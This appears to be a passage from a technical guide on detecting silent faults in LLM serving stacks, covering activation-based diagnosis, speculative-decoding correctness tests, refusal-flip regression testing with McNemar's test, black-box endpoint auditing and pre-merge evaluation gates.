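| System | Change in task accuracy (95% interval) | Mismatched tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.3 points (−1.6 to +0.7) | 0.73% |
| Faulty | −1.6 points (−3.6 to +0.3) | 2.0% |

Both accuracy intervals include zero, so only the mismatch rate could show that the second system was faulty. The agents' development tests stopped at 2,048 tokens and never reached the fault, so it went unnoticed until the final check, which used answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Test texts need to be as long as the conversations that the service handles.

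### Finding the faulty component

Comparing logits may show that the new code is wrong without showing where the error is. Gu and colleagues built Ekka, a diagnosis tool that tries to locate the error by comparing activations from the suspect engine with those from a reference, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library. A language model does most of the matching.

Ekka first maps components, working out which parts of the two programs do the same job. Component names are unreliable for this. Transformers computes the queries, keys and values for attention in three separate components, while vLLM computes them in one. Both programs have a component called RotaryEmbedding, but the one in Transformers calculates a rotation and the one in vLLM applies it. Ekka gives the language model a condensed outline of each program and lets it look up the code behind ambiguous names. A validator rejects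 components that don't exist and requires a reason for any left unmatched.

**Activation alignment.** Matching components may store the same numbers in different arrangements. To compare the attention components, Ekka has to join the three outputs from Transformers end to end and remove an extra dimension. The language model writes a short program for each conversion. It aligned about 88% of the relevant components correctly when it had tools and error messages, compared with about 7% when it had to write the program in one attempt without them.

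**Error analysis.** Ekka then computes an error ratio for each component:

R = ‖X_new − Y‖ / ‖X_ref − Y‖

X_new is the suspect engine's output at low precision, X_ref is the reference's output at low precision, and Y is the reference's output at full precision. The double bars mean the overall distance between two sets of numbers. (The actual formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

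The denominator measures how much error low precision causes in correct code. If the reference's low-precision output is 0.020 from Y and the new code's is 0.019, the ratio is 0.95, and rounding could account for all the error. If the new code's output is 0.34 from Y, the ratio is 17. The attention component had this ratio in the Gemma 3 fault, where vLLM limited every layer to recent text.

Errors also spread to later components, so many components may have high ratios. Ekka uses change-point analysis to find the first component from which the ratio stays high. Suppose the ratios, in order, are 1.0, 6.2, 0.9, 1.1, 17, 15 and 19. The 6.2 is probably an alignment mistake, because the ratio returns to normal at the next component. The fifth component is the likely cause.

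Ekka treats ratios up to 1.5 as normal. In tests of correct engines, the median ratio for each combination of engine and model was between 0.86 and 1.09, and 99% of components were below 1.41. In nine known bugs, the faulty components had ratios from 3.13 to 1,093.75.

On the benchmark of 17 silent errors, Ekka listed the faulty component among its top three candidates in 80% of single attempts. Given five attempts, it did so at least once for 88% of the errors. A developer would still have to check the candidates and work out which attempt was right. Each case cost about $30 on average, which is little compared with the three months developers took to trace the Gemma 3 fault.

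On a subset of nine bugs, Ekka's single attempts succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 60% and 48% for two general coding agents using the same language model. All three did worse with a weaker model, so newer models may improve on these figures.

The benchmark probably makes diagnosis look easier than it usually is. Gu and colleagues chose bugs they could reproduce, which excluded some that needed very large models, particular hardware or unusual combinations of simultaneous requests. Ekka is also poorly suited to faults in scheduling and concurrency. Comparing activations would not have found the approximate top-k fault in Claude either, because the sampling code dropped the best token after the model had computed its scores.

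### When only the distribution should match

Sampling code needs a test of whether each token appears as often as it should. Speculative decoding is a good example because its rule is exact and a one-line mistake can break it.

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives the rule for accepting or replacing a proposed token. Let p be the large model's distribution (the target) and q the small model's (the draft). The small model proposes a token x, and the code accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If the code rejects x, it samples a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to 1.

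Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, with p = (0.6, 0.4) and q = (0.8, 0.2). The small model proposes A too often, so the code accepts A only 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the time. It always accepts B.

| Proposed token | Probability of proposal | Proposed and accepted | Proposed and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The difference p − q is (−0.2, 0.2). Its positive part is (0, 0.2), which scales up to (0, 1), so every replacement is B. The code returns A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the same probabilities as the large model.

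The rule works for any p and q because accepted proposals contribute min(p, q) to each token's probability, replacements contribute max(p − q, 0), and the two always add up to p.

Suppose an engineer samples the replacement from p itself. Of the 0.2 probability that the code rejects, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 goes to A and 0.08 goes to B, so the result is (0.72, 0.28). A reviewer could easily miss the mistake because sampling from the large model's distribution sounds right. Modular's *rejection_sampler*, a documentation page for a serving framework, says its function "resamples from the target distribution when rejected". Read literally, this describes the faulty rule, though it may just be loose wording for correct code.

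Greedy tests cannot detect the mistake. At temperature zero, the large model's distribution p becomes (1, 0), so both versions accept A if the small model proposes it and reject B. After rejecting B, the correct code samples from the positive part of (1, 0) − (0, 1), which is (1, 0), and the faulty code samples from p, which is also (1, 0), so both return A. A greedy test may not even run the faulty line, since some programs, including Chordiya's, handle temperature zero separately.

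Sampling exposes the mistake quickly in this example. In 1,000 draws, the faulty code returns A about 720 times instead of 600, and chance typically moves the count by about 15. But the error shrinks as the small model matches the target more closely, because the code rejects fewer tokens. With q = (0.62, 0.38), the faulty code returns A 61.2% of the time, and the engineer would need about 15,000 draws for the shift to be three times the typical chance variation. A good test therefore includes some drafts that match the target badly.

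Chordiya tested a new implementation in three stages. The first ran the acceptance rule on its own 50,000 times for each of four made-up pairs of distributions, some badly matched, and compared the results with the known targets. The second ran the whole decoder on simple artificial models. The third compared about 9,200 tokens from real models with a similar number produced without speculation. None of the tests found a significant difference at the chosen threshold. The first stage is the most sensitive to a wrong replacement rule, because the tester controls both distributions and knows the right answer.

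### Sampling features that change the scores

A correct acceptance rule can still receive the wrong probabilities. Engines often adjust the logits before sampling, for instance to ban certain words or prevent an answer from ending too soon. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these adjustments work properly with speculative decoding.

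The test used tiny models with vocabularies of seven to ten tokens and outputs of at most four tokens, so a program could calculate the exact probability of every output. It drew 200,000 samples with speculative decoding on and 200,000 with it off. In llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, ordinary sampling passed, but setting a minimum answer length shifted the probability of some set of outputs by at least 14.7 percentage points. The length check counted proposed tokens that the model had not yet accepted, so answers could end before reaching the minimum.

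The fault changed the distribution of answer lengths by about 14% but the first-token distribution by only 0.3%, so a test that compared only first tokens could easily have missed it.

A test of a new code path should confirm that the path ran, because the outputs can match even when it didn't. In one of the study's configurations, the engine never proposed any tokens, so speculative decoding was effectively off. The two sets of outputs matched, but Ding and colleagues recorded the result as inconclusive.

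An older release of vLLM had related, publicly known faults. When it checked proposed tokens, it ignored some settings, including lists of banned words and allowed tokens. The method detected these faults in every valid test where they could appear. A simpler statistical comparison of the outputs did equally well, so a reviewer doesn't need the full method to catch errors of this size.

Most of these experiments used artificial models, and none estimated how often real users would notice such faults. One test used a small trained model and a prompt chosen after a pilot. The first token belonged to a fixed set 80% of the time without speculative decoding and 14% of the time with it, because a processor in the Transformers library kept information from tokens the model had not yet accepted.

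### Deterministic inference as a review aid

An engine that gives identical results at any load makes some of these comparisons much simpler. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes an attempt to make vLLM match TorchTitan, a separate program for training models, bit for bit. The developers audited every kernel call in the forward pass and report that testing was then straightforward, because they could check for exact equality. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide to the training library verl, recommends the library's deterministic mode for checking that code changes have no silent effects.

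When a change shouldn't affect the arithmetic, such as a cleanup of the scheduler, requiring exactly equal outputs is a much stricter test than allowing a tolerance. It can reveal a fault that changes only one token in a million, if the test text triggers it. Engineers can also replay a failed request and get the same failure, which Anthropic's engineers often could not do with the top-k fault in 2025.

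Testing for an exact match is less useful when a new kernel adds numbers in a different order, because the comparison needs a tolerance even if the kernel is correct. A batch-invariant engine may also give different results when the number of GPUs sharing a model changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this problem.

A deterministic program can also be consistently wrong, and so can one that uses a fixed random seed. If a faulty sampler returns A with probability 0.72, one seed gives the same token on every run, so repeated runs can't measure that probability. Seeding can itself introduce errors. In an older vLLM engine, Ding and colleagues found an output whose probability rose from 0.024 to 0.069 when they turned on speculation for requests with fixed seeds. The probability hardly changed for requests without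 fixed seeds.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower, so an operator may use them for tests and faster ones for customers. Engineers would then learn little from the tests about the production kernels. A deterministic mode is still useful for testing, but engineers also need to check that the production kernels match the reference within a tolerance at realistic batch sizes.

### When the reference is wrong

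Agreement with a reference implementation shows only that the two programs do the same thing. If the old code mistakenly leaves out the beginning-of-sequence token, a rewrite that also leaves it out will pass the test, while one that corrects the mistake will fail.

When the two versions disagree, the engineer needs another way to tell which is right. Recomputing the result at full precision can show which has the larger rounding error, but it can't reveal a wrong formula that both calculations use. A third implementation helps if it was written independently. Even then, all three may read the same faulty file, such as the chat template that reportedly made InternVL3 less accurate.

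Small cases with a known answer are more reliable than a comparison with another engine, which may itself be wrong. Ding and colleagues checked ordinary decoding against their exact calculations before using it to judge speculative decoding. If ordinary decoding had failed that check, they would have discarded the comparison.

### When the change is supposed to alter outputs

A reference comparison can still test part of a deliberate change if the new feature has a setting at which it should do nothing. Li and colleagues required every patch to reproduce the original system by default. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) suggests similar tests for other features, such as running a context compressor in a mode that returns the text unchanged. Likewise, code that adds a 4-bit KV cache should leave outputs unchanged when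 an operator selects the old 16-bit format.

Some deliberate changes also come with a limit that an engineer can check. Leviathan and colleagues describe a looser version of speculative decoding that multiplies the small model's probability, q, by a number l between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the large model's probability, p. No token's probability can then exceed p/l. In the two-token example, l = 0.5 makes the code accept every proposal, so it returns the small model's distribution, (0.8, 0.2), which is within the limits of 1.2 and 0.8. But staying within these limits doesn't show that the answers are acceptable, particularly if the small model refuses less reliably than the large one.

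The size of a change in token probabilities is a poor guide to how much it affects the quality of answers. Kaplan compared a 3-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B with the original, using another language model to rate answers on a seven-point scale. The two versions' token probabilities differed more on English prose than on hard math and programming problems, but the 3-bit version's rating fell by 0.46 points on prose and 1.11 points on the hard problems. A different word often works as well in prose, while a different digit can make a calculation wrong. In an earlier experiment that Kaplan describes, substituting a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome at 23.3% of digits but only 3.3% of punctuation marks.

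For such changes, Kaplan sets the largest acceptable loss in advance and checks whether the data rule out a larger one. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test may miss a serious loss. In a test with 220 prompts and a limit of 0.3 points, a 4-bit version passed and the 3-bit version failed, losing 0.70 points overall. The ratings did not cover refusals.

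## Behavioral regression tests

A behavioral regression test runs the old and new versions of the serving stack on the same prompts and counts the answers that changed in a way that matters. It compares the answers themselves rather than logits or token probabilities.

To test an 8-bit KV cache, for example, an engineer could:

1. Choose the prompts and write down, before running any of them, what would count as a change.
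2. Run every prompt through both versions with the settings that production uses, including the chips, chat template, temperature and usual batch sizes.
3. Score each answer, for instance as a refusal, partial help or compliance.
4. Pair the two results for each prompt.
5. Count the flips in each direction.
6. Read the answers that flipped.

As in a reference comparison, the engineer should also compare two runs of the old version. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision-making model can shrink before its choices change, does this by rerunning the original model with other batch sizes and orderings. If 8 in 1,000 answers differ between two runs of the old version, a difference of 9 in 1,000 between the old and new versions is no evidence of a fault.

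### Choosing the prompts

A test set needs several kinds of prompt, because each can reveal faults that the others miss.

| Prompts | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Requests near the refusal boundary | Small shifts toward refusal or compliance |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | New refusals of legitimate questions |
| Knowledge and reasoning questions | General damage to the model's answers |
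| Long conversations | Cache and attention faults that need thousands of tokens |
| Tool calls | Faults in templates and output parsing |
| Several languages | Tokenizer faults, and refusals that weaken in one language |
| Cases from past incidents | The return of a known fault |

To find requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance, an engineer can sample the old version several times and keep the prompts that it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Blatantly harmful requests are less useful for detecting small shifts. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B refused or answered more consistently on prompts with words such as "bomb" or "hack", and less consistently on prompts of several sentences, though both correlations were weak. The test set still needs some blatantly harmful requests, because even one genuine change from refusing to answering would be serious.

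Choosing prompts by their results can bias the test. Suppose an engineer runs the old version once, keeps the 1,000 prompts it refused, and compares those refusals with the new version's answers. Every flip must then go toward compliance, even if the two versions are identical. Running the old version again on the chosen prompts avoids this bias. Borderline prompts also flip more often than ordinary traffic, so their flip rate doesn't predict how many users a change will affect. When Kadadekar repeated the batching test on a smaller, enriched set of prompts, the automated flip rate for safety prompts was 1.68%, up from 0.51%.

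Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", show whether a lower compliance rate is an improvement. Without them, a version that refuses everything would look safest. Knowledge and reasoning questions serve as controls. If their results flip as often as those for harmful requests, the change has probably disturbed the model's answers in general, and engineers have less reason to suspect a problem specific to refusals.

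A regression test based on an incident needs to reproduce the conditions that triggered the fault as well as the prompt. The Claude Code caching bug appeared only after an hour's break in a session, and the approximate top-k fault appeared only on TPUs. If an engineer saved just the text of a failed request, both tests would probably pass even with the bugs still present.

### Why an unchanged average can hide change

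In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced counting flips, answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, to judge compressed language models. They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel, which is surprising because on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer has to land on the one correct option. But models are less sure of their wrong answers, so small errors change those answers more easily. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 70B's first choice led its second by an average of 0.758 in probability when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. In one 4-bit version of the model,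 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed.

Suppose a model with these rates starts with 650 right answers out of 1,000. About 33 of them become wrong. About 46 of the 350 wrong answers change, and if 40% of those change to the correct option, the model gains about 18 right answers. Accuracy falls by only about 1.5 points, although about 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

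The idea is older. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) cites a 2021 study that measured how often compressed versions of BERT, an earlier language model, gave the same labels as the original. Other researchers had studied "churn" and "negative flips" in retrained models.

Flips can matter even when accuracy holds, although many of them only replace one near-guess with another. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely matches the benchmark, but they also found that compressed models with more flips did worse in multi-turn conversations. Flips matter even more for refusals. If a new version starts to help with 20 requests for malware and starts to refuse 20 requests for song lyrics, its refusal rate stays the same, but the harm from the lost refusals far outweighs the benefit of the new ones.

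Felicio extended the work to individual tokens by measuring the share of positions in a fixed text where a model's top token changes. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, this share closely followed total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Total variation is 0.2 for the earlier four-token fault with a KL divergence of 0.094. The median ratio of the share of changed positions to total variation was 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.02 over a text suggests that the top token changes at about 2% of positions.

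KL divergence tracked flip rates less reliably than total variation did. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models, measured on different texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL divergence was lower for the model with more flips in 11% of cases, and total variation was lower for that model in 1%. An engineer could use total variation to decide which changes need a closer look. It can't replace scored answers, because a different token may not change an answer's meaning.

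### Testing whether the flips lean one way

Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 harmful requests through both versions and gets these results:

| | New version refuses | New version complies |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 968 | 12 |
| Old version complies | 3 | 17 |

Twelve requests flipped toward compliance and three toward refusal. McNemar's test measures how likely such a lopsided split would be by chance, using only these 15 flips and not the 985 requests whose result stayed the same. If the change had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of 12 or more flips toward compliance would then be (455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 32,768, or about 1.76%. Doubling this to include equally lopsided splits toward refusal gives a p-value of about 0.035.

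By the usual 5% standard, this is evidence that the new version complies more often. The estimated increase is 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.7.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the old version had complied with 20 requests and the new one with 29 in two separate sets of 1,000, the p-value would be about 0.19. Most of the uncertainty in that comparison comes from which requests happen to be in each set, and giving both versions the same requests removes that source of uncertainty.

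McNemar's test can't show significance at the 5% level with fewer than six flips, because even five in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625. It also detects only an imbalance between the two directions. If eight requests flipped toward compliance and seven toward refusal, the p-value would be 1, yet the new version would be answering eight requests that the old version refused. Engineers therefore need to read the flips whatever the p-value, particularly for requests that the model should never help with.

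Running many tests produces false alarms. If an engineer tests seven categories of prompt separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 30%. The engineer can avoid this by choosing one main comparison in advance or by using a stricter threshold for each category.

### How many prompts a test needs

Pairing isn't always possible. In a canary release, for example, each version answers different users. Suppose the old version complies with 1.0% of harmful requests, and the engineer wants to detect a rise to 1.5%. The standard formula gives the number of requests needed for each version:

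n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005²

The result is about 7,700. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The square of the difference has the greatest effect, so to detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.25%, the engineer would need about 28,000 requests per version.

A paired test can use fewer prompts. If the rise to 1.5% came from 0.7% of requests flipping toward compliance and 0.2% toward refusal, about 2,800 prompts would be enough. That is still far more than Larsen's 876 harmful prompts, which combined two standard safety benchmarks. Pairing helps less as random flips become more common, for example at a high temperature.

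Even if none of 1,000 refused requests flips to compliance, the true flip rate could be as high as about 0.3%. A useful test report includes the smallest change the test could reliably have detected, as Kadadekar's does for the study of shared batches.

### Repeated answers to the same prompt

When outputs are sampled, one answer may not represent how a version handles a prompt. If both versions comply with a request 10% of the time, one will comply and the other won't in 18% of single-answer comparisons (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). These random differences go in both directions and can hide a real change in behavior.

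Collecting several answers per prompt helps. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared single answers with the majority decision from five. At temperature 0, they agreed 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, single answers agreed with the majority of five 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three did so 94.8% of the time. However, majority decisions are a poor summary for safety because they can hide changes that compliance rates would reveal. If a version's compliance with a request rises from 5% to 30%, most of its answers are still refusals.

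Ten answers to each of 100 prompts are not equivalent to one answer to each of 1,000 prompts. In the extreme case where a model always refuses 90 of the prompts and always complies with the other 10, the nine extra answers to each prompt add no information about other requests. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points for the compliance rate, when the correct figure is 3 points.

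The engineer should instead treat the prompt as the unit of analysis and calculate the difference between the two versions' compliance rates on each prompt. A bootstrap can then estimate the uncertainty in the average difference. It draws whole prompts at random, with replacement, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times to measure how much the average varies. Broadwater used a paired bootstrap of this kind to compare temperatures.

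Broadwater also found that estimates of the failure rate improved little after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. Beyond that point, an engineer with a fixed budget would usually learn more from new prompts. If the engineer sends all the requests for one prompt at once, the same temporary fault may affect all the answers, so it helps to spread the requests over different times and machines.

### When the test itself misleads

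**Scorer errors.** A program that looks for "I can't" may miss the phrase when it has a curly apostrophe and count a refusal as compliance. In Kadadekar's batching study, only 17 in every 63 flips were genuine. At that rate, about four of the 15 flips in the earlier example would remain, and McNemar's test could not reach the 5% level even if all four went the same way.

Using a language model as the judge reduces some of these errors and introduces others. Larsen's judge gave different labels to 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 answers. At that rate, 1,000 unchanged answers would produce about 36 false flips. If 18 of them went each way, the split of 12 to 3 would become 30 to 21, and the p-value would rise from 0.035 to about 0.26. An engineer can prevent this error by automatically giving identical answers the same label.

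Two judges can also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of answers. In their most common disagreement, one called an answer a refusal and the other called it partial help. An engineer should therefore use the same judge for both versions, hide which version wrote each answer, and have people read the flips the judge reports. Those people should also read a sample of the unchanged results, because the judge can miss flips.

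The definition of failure can matter as much as the judge. Broadwater compared Gemma 3N with GPT-OSS-20B at temperature zero under three definitions. Gemma failed 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful answers counted as failures, and 11.37 times as often when other failures to refuse counted too. When gibberish also counted, the ratio fell to 2.49. An engineer who chose the definition after seeing the results could make a change look much better or worse.

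A benchmark is saturated when models answer nearly every question correctly. Both versions may then score 99%, partly because few questions are close calls. Dutta and colleagues found that one 4-bit scheme flipped 3–6% of answers on an easy test of physical common sense, but 8–16% on the harder MMLU. A set of obviously harmful requests that every version refuses has the same weakness. Engineers need to replace such prompts as models improve, while keeping a few to check for severe faults.

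In 2025, benchmarks that scored only Claude's final answers missed isolated mistakes because Claude often recovered from them. A test can also check the whole answer for characters from the wrong language, broken syntax or repeated text.

Longer tasks leave more room for an error to do lasting damage. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a possible example among companies that host DeepSeek's models. A host's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had little relation to how far its output departed from that of DeepSeek's own service. But the host with the largest occasional departures passed 82.6% of the Terminal-Bench agent tasks with the least model output and only 13.6% of those with the most. This is weak evidence that serving faults caused the drop, because longer tasks are often harder on any host, the gap between this host and the others did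 not grow steadily with length, and the researchers ran the two tests at different times.

**Settings that differ from production.** A component can work well in isolation but badly with the rest of the stack. Red Hat's *How to prevent AI inference stack silent failures* (2026) gives an example with vLLM and OGX, a layer that passes requests between applications and inference engines. The company upgraded each one separately, then both together, and measured how well OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model used tools over several turns.

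| OGX | vLLM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 44.8% |
| Old | New | 46.0% |
| New | Old | 43.6% |
| New | New | 51.4% |

Upgrading only OGX appeared to make the model worse, though the 1.2-point drop might be due to chance. The much larger gain from upgrading both shows that the effect of upgrading one component can depend on the version of the other. An engineer who sent test prompts directly to vLLM would not have tested OGX.

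### Detecting changes from outside

Many people use a model through an endpoint, an address at which a company serves the model, and cannot see the serving code. They can still compare the endpoint's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model or with earlier answers from the same endpoint.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this into a statistical test. The tester samples about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both the endpoint and a trusted copy. The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where their characters match. If both sources have the same distribution, answers from different sources should resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. To check whether a gap between these similarities could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the source labels many times and recalculate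 the gap each time.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference did not necessarily mean worse answers, and on programming problems the size of the difference was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy.

Later methods made frequent checks cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent endpoints the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They estimated that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, 34 of them in models with public weights. They had no independent record to check these against.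 Of the four companies they asked about earlier changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method also works only on endpoints that return token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

Prompts that leave a model nearly tied between two or more first tokens offer a way around this. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for short prompts that produced more than one first token at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model usually breaks such a tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using at most five of these prompts per endpoint, and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.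 An engineer inside a company could use the same prompts as an alarm that takes little compute, but harmless changes in rounding might also set it off.

Other tests are designed to identify which model is answering. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". The answers from 92 matched the model that the host claimed to serve. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4. Twenty-two endpoints answered differently from other hosts of the same model, though most of the 22 appeared to be serving the right model. Some hosts, for instance, had switched off the model's reasoning. Resellers may be less reliable. *KBF* (2026) flagged 12 of 42 endpoints on eleven resale platforms, and 10 of the 12 were sold as one of two Claude models.

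A host can also change answers by adding its own instructions to each prompt. Parikh found 19 endpoints that charged for more input tokens than other hosts did for the same message, and 15 of them still appeared to serve the claimed model. According to Parikh, *AgentProv* (2026) found that an added prompt made two tests for substituted models reject many models that were what the host claimed. Model Equality Testing rejected 67% of them. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which compares an endpoint with a local copy using ordinary-looking requests, rejected 53%. *AgentProv*'s own test records which of several equivalent tools the model picks, a choice that an added prompt is less likely to affect. The rejections by the other two tests are errors only if the goal is to identify the weights the host runs. A customer whose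 application has started to behave differently would also want to know about the added prompt.

Some developers of open-weight models check the companies that host their models. Wu and colleagues describe Moonshot AI's Kimi Vendor Verifier, which uses about 4,000 requests to test whether hosted Kimi models call tools correctly, handle images, reason at length and complete coding tasks. This is close to a behavioral regression test because it tests whether the service works without requiring identical output. In their own audit, Wu and colleagues found that all six outside hosts of DeepSeek differed statistically from the official service on 12 short test prompts, but the audit didn't show whether any was worse to use.

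Passing such a test is limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to resellers' responses to harmful requests and math and science questions, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested. A host that recognizes a public test can send its requests to a faithful copy of the model and serve everyone else a cheaper model.

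## Review rules and evaluation gates before a change is merged

Tests protect users only if someone runs them before a change goes live and a bad result can stop it. An evaluation gate is a rule that blocks a merge or release unless the new code achieves specified evaluation results. Running every test on every change would be too slow and expensive, so a reviewer must first decide which tests a change needs.

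### What to ask about a serving change

A reviewer can start with five questions:

1. Does the author claim identical output, an identical distribution or an intended difference?
2. Which models, chips, batch sizes and features does the change reach?
3. What evidence supports the claim, and does it come from those setups?
4. Does the change remove a workaround, and if so, why did someone add it?
5. How would the team undo the change, and how long would that take?

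SGLang's contribution guide calls for an accuracy evaluation if the code changes model output, so a contributor who wrongly believes the output stays the same would skip it. An older SGLang page calls for benchmark results whenever someone modifies a kernel or a model's architecture. The older rule is easier to enforce because a reviewer can see from the diff whether it applies.

The answer to the second question is often longer than the author expects. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026) lists GPU type, batch size, precision and compiler state among the things that can change a performance result. It concludes that developers need long end-to-end tests of both accuracy and speed, which take a lot of time and labor. A change that affects three kinds of chip, four models and five batch sizes has 60 combinations to test. The reviewer might accept tests of every chip at its smallest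 and largest batch sizes, plus any setup that has failed before.

Knowing why a workaround exists may not be enough to remove it safely. Anthropic's engineers knew why they had added one in December 2024, but it was also hiding another fault. A reviewer can ask the author to remove only the workaround, run the code on every affected chip, and count how often the old symptom returns.

Reverting the diff may not be enough to undo a change. For example, if the new code writes a shared cache in a new format, the old code may be unable to read it.

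### A worked example

Suppose an engineer rewrites the top-p code. The old version sorts the whole vocabulary by probability and keeps tokens from the top until their total reaches p. Sorting is slow, so the new version guesses a cutoff probability, adds up the probabilities of all tokens at or above it, and adjusts the guess until it finds the highest cutoff whose total still reaches p. The diff also deletes a line, labeled as a workaround, that always keeps the most probable token. The engineer describes the change as "Faster top-p, no change in behavior".

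The reviewer asks what the engineer means by "no change." Users' answers are sampled, so the engineer must be claiming that the distribution of answers is identical. The top-p code only decides which tokens to keep, before the random draw. Given the same logits, both versions should therefore keep exactly the same tokens, and the engineer can test this without sampling.

While reading the diff, the reviewer notices that the two versions treat ties differently. If tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 and p is 0.7, the old code stops after A and B, which total 0.75. The new code sets its cutoff at 0.15, so it also includes C.

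| Version | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| New | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

Ties are common at low precision, so the engineer adds a rule that breaks them the way the old code did.

A search of the codebase shows that ordinary sampling and speculative decoding both call this function. The service uses two kinds of chip, and the reviewer chooses batch sizes of 1, 8, 64 and 256, which makes 16 setups. In each setup, the engineer feeds 100,000 saved sets of logits to both versions of the function. This is quick because the model doesn't have to run.

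In every setup, the two versions keep different tokens at about 20 positions. The versions add the probabilities in different orders, and at these positions the running total is within rounding error of p. About one 500-token answer in ten would contain such a position. If the token that only one version keeps typically has a probability of 2%, the difference would change about 0.2% of answers. The reviewer accepts this difference and records the estimate.

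In one setup, with batches of 256 on the second kind of chip, the new code also drops the most probable token at three positions. That is fewer than 20, but this fault is far more serious because the dropped token may be the only sensible one. It would affect about 1.5% of 500-token answers. The version history shows that a colleague added the deleted line a year earlier to stop the same symptom. The engineer restores the line and will propose removing it in a separate change once someone has found the cause, so that the team can undo either change without the other.

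The saved logits bypass the code that reads each user's top-p setting, so the reviewer also asks for a behavioral regression test through the normal API. The test includes requests near the refusal boundary, and its results show no shift toward compliance. The engineer then adds a switch that restores the old function and tries it on a test server. The switch has a removal date because leftover switches accumulate, as they did in Codex.

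The description now includes the claim, the setups tested, the known differences and how to revert the change. The reviewer found the tie problem by reading the code, but the dropped token appeared only when the code ran with a particular chip and batch size.

### Three tiers of gates

A team can run cheap checks on everything and save expensive ones for the changes most likely to need them. One possible arrangement, with rough targets for delay, is:

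| | Every commit | Changes to listed files | Every release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Kernel outputs, saved logits, exact prompt tokens | Flips on a few thousand prompts | Broad safety and capability suites |
| Delay | Minutes | Hours | A day or more |
| Cost | A few chips | Several chips for each model | Many chips, and people to read answers |
| Who may override | An owner of the code | The owner of the evaluation, but never the author | A named release manager, with the safety team's agreement |
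| Record | Failed check and reason | Scores, flips and an expiry date for the override | Accepted risks and who accepted them |

The list of files for the middle tier should include chat templates, sampling code, number formats, routing rules and the versions of outside libraries. It will still have gaps, so the team also needs to run the same tests regularly on the whole codebase. vLLM's *Nightly* dashboard, for example, compares each night's evaluation results with the previous night's. If a score drops after 40 merges, engineers can find the one responsible in about six runs by repeatedly halving the range. The team should also compare results with a fixed baseline, because comparing only with the previous night can miss a slow decline. A loss of 0.2 points a night would look like noise but add up to 4 points in 20 nights.

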